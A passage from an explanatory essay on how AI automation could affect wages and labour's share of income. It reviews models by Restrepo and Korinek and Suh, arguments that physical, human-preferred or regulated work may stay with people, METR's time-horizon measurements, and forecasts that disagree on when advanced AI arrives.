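| 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 per cent |
| 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 per cent |

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far away this might be. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹, equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times, and even then labour's share could be as high as half. But AI may need much less computing for a job than a brain uses. People's work would then be worth less, and their share would shrink sooner.

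Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they did before. But the proof assumes that only computing and human skill are scarce, and he accepts that it fails if people in the zone must compete with the AI economy for land or energy. It also compares total pay with that in an economy where computers do no work at all, so total pay could rise for decades and then lose most of the gain without contradicting the result.

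The path to this economy depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total pay rises throughout. If computing power is plentiful but firms lack the methods to automate some tasks, each discovery automates a task at once. Workers who can still do something that AI can't may earn very high pay for a time, because the rest of production depends on them. When AI learns the last of their tasks, their pay drops suddenly to the ceiling. High pay in an occupation such as radiology therefore does not show that it is safe from automation.

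Restrepo has sat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025, but his result does not make the industry look good. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in the economy he describes "we would not be missed".

### Falling wages before full automation

Restrepo focuses mainly on where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus on how it gets there. They rank tasks by how much computing it takes to automate them, and as computing grows, machines take over harder tasks. The result depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually do everything; otherwise some human work always remains.

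Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) sets out their four scenarios:

- In business as usual, there are always harder tasks for people, and output grows by about 2 per cent a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same thing happens within 5 years.
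- In the last scenario, a burst of automation takes over many tasks and then slows down. Wages fall, but they eventually start growing again.

Wages can collapse early because automation and investment have opposite effects on them. Automation lowers wages by leaving workers to compete for fewer tasks, while investment in more machines raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. The table shows the wage, in units of output, in a simplified version of the model where a machine does as much as one worker in any task it can do and customers divide their spending equally among all tasks.

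| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Wage with 8 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| 60 per cent | 1.80 | 2.73 |
| 80 per cent | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 90 per cent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If automation advances from 40 to 60 per cent of tasks while the number of machines doubles, the wage rises from 2.05 to 2.73. If automation then reaches 90 per cent before firms can add more machines, the wage falls to 1.00, the same as a machine costs. Only people can do the remaining tenth of the tasks, but there are too many workers for those tasks. The other workers have to do tasks that machines can also do, where nobody will pay them more than a machine costs.

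Wages grow at first even in the scenarios that end in collapse, so we can't tell from a few years of rising pay whether business as usual will continue.

### Work that might stay with people

Both models depend on the assumption that AI can do every task at some finite cost. Physical work is the most obvious challenge to that assumption. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that machines are bad at things people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks cost more to automate than mental ones. It concludes that physical bottlenecks could keep the labour share above zero even if computing grew without limit.

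Suppose a house costs $200,000 to build, half for design, management and paperwork and half for work on site. If AI made the first half almost free, the house would cost about $100,000, and nearly all of the labour cost would go to builders. If people then wanted more houses, builders' pay would probably rise. This would last only until robots could do the building cheaply. The paper leaves it to future research to measure how much more it costs to automate physical work than office work, so we can't yet use its model to estimate whether builders' gains would last five years or fifty.

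Some customers may insist on having a person do the work. Restrepo asks in response whether anyone would still choose a human therapist over a tireless AI as good as the best therapists in the world, or keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His examples are persuasive where customers want a result, but less so where the person is part of what they are buying. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch human champions.

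If no amount of computing can replace a worker, that worker's pay has no fixed limit and depends on how much customers want to spend. If customers spent a tenth of their income on services that had to come from people, those workers would receive up to a tenth of all income, however rich the economy became. But few of today's jobs are like a chess champion's, where customers specifically want a person, and a few stars might earn most of the money spent on such work.

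Laws can also reserve work for people, as European law does with diagnostic AI, and someone has to answer for mistakes and pay compensation. Such rules are better at keeping a person signing off on the work than at preserving the number of jobs. If one doctor could responsibly check ten times as many scans with AI, a hospital might need fewer doctors unless patients wanted many more scans. Parliaments can also change the rules once people trust the machines.

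Employers also have a reason to keep people while AI is unreliable. In a January note on its tests, METR (2026) pointed out that AI may have to succeed at least 98 per cent of the time before some tasks are worth automating, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. An AI that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 35 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, it will complete all ten 82 per cent of the time. Until AI is reliable enough to work alone, people who can find and correct its errors are valuable, though there is less of this work as it improves.

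### AI as a normal technology

Slow adoption may do more to preserve human work than any single kind of task. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it also calls normal, so the word doesn't imply small effects. The paper distinguishes between better AI methods, useful products built on them, and people's adoption of those products. Each takes its own time, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects on the economy to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI.

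Their reasoning fits the slow spread of electric motors in factories. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply it to medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see the next step as working out how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

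Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

This view is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is weaker as an argument that new work will go to people in the end, because slow adoption only delays the ceiling on pay. Whether controlling AI remains a human job also depends on whether AI learns to supervise other AI reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they do not know what comes after it.

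Adoption may also be uneven. Hospitals have to satisfy regulators, but a new firm that starts with AI agents has no old routines to change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. An AI company is about the easiest place to adopt AI, so adoption is probably slower in most other places.

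### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, using the time skilled people take on each task as a measure of its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in 50% of attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the trend continued for another year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

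The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the re-analysis could not test.

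Most of METR's tasks are in software, and AI does worse where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Records of real work also show shorter horizons. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own in 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such company data that forecasts based on test results greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing. But OpenAI's success rates at least doubled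 in seven months, which is stronger evidence for a later arrival of AI that can do most jobs than for a stall in progress.

### Two very different sets of dates

Some of the earliest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

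Their main evidence is a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

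In the group's April 2025 scenario, AI automated its own development in 2027. At the end of that year the group moved its forecasts later, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, spoke of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought them forward again. It is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but swings of several years within twelve months show how much these forecasts depend on the latest evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also expects rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

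In the spring, a panel of AI experts gave much later dates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate forecasting, said 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

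The gap is partly due to timing, because the panel answered before METR's November reports. The panel may also have underestimated AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The panel's definition of AGI required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AI cost five times as much as people, the ceiling on pay would be five times the current wage, and most employers would have no reason to switch. Jobs could therefore survive AGI as the panel defined it, at least until it became cheaper.

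These dates affect whether people could move into new work even if it appeared, because new specialties take time to learn. If METR's trend continued, AI's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year training course, and a student could graduate with a skill that AI had learned in the meantime. If AI took decades to spread, young people would have time to choose different occupations, as they did after dial telephones arrived.

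### How trade could boom without jobs

Trade requires buyers, sellers and something to exchange, but not workers. Suppose a customer pays an AI agent $10 for a report on which house to buy. The agent pays $3 to a second agent for data on local prices, $2 to a third to check the sums, $1 to a fourth for a map and $2 for computing. These five sales add up to $18 of trade, and none of the money has to go to wages.

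Such trade could also be new and unforeseen. Agents might buy things that no person would bother to buy, such as a few seconds of spare computing time. Software would do the work that brokers, reporters and sellers did on earlier networks.

The $10 in the example would go to whoever owned the computing, the data and the software. Customers need an income before they can buy anything, but total income rises in Restrepo's model, so somebody can afford the output. Most of that income goes to the owners of computing, who could spend it on themselves or invest it in more data centres. Sales between companies would keep growing either way.

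Other people could take part as customers only if they had savings, shares, public payments or wages from the work that remained. Restrepo mentions two ways to spread the income. A government could pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and share out the income from it. Either policy would let people buy what the new trade produced without giving them a job in it.
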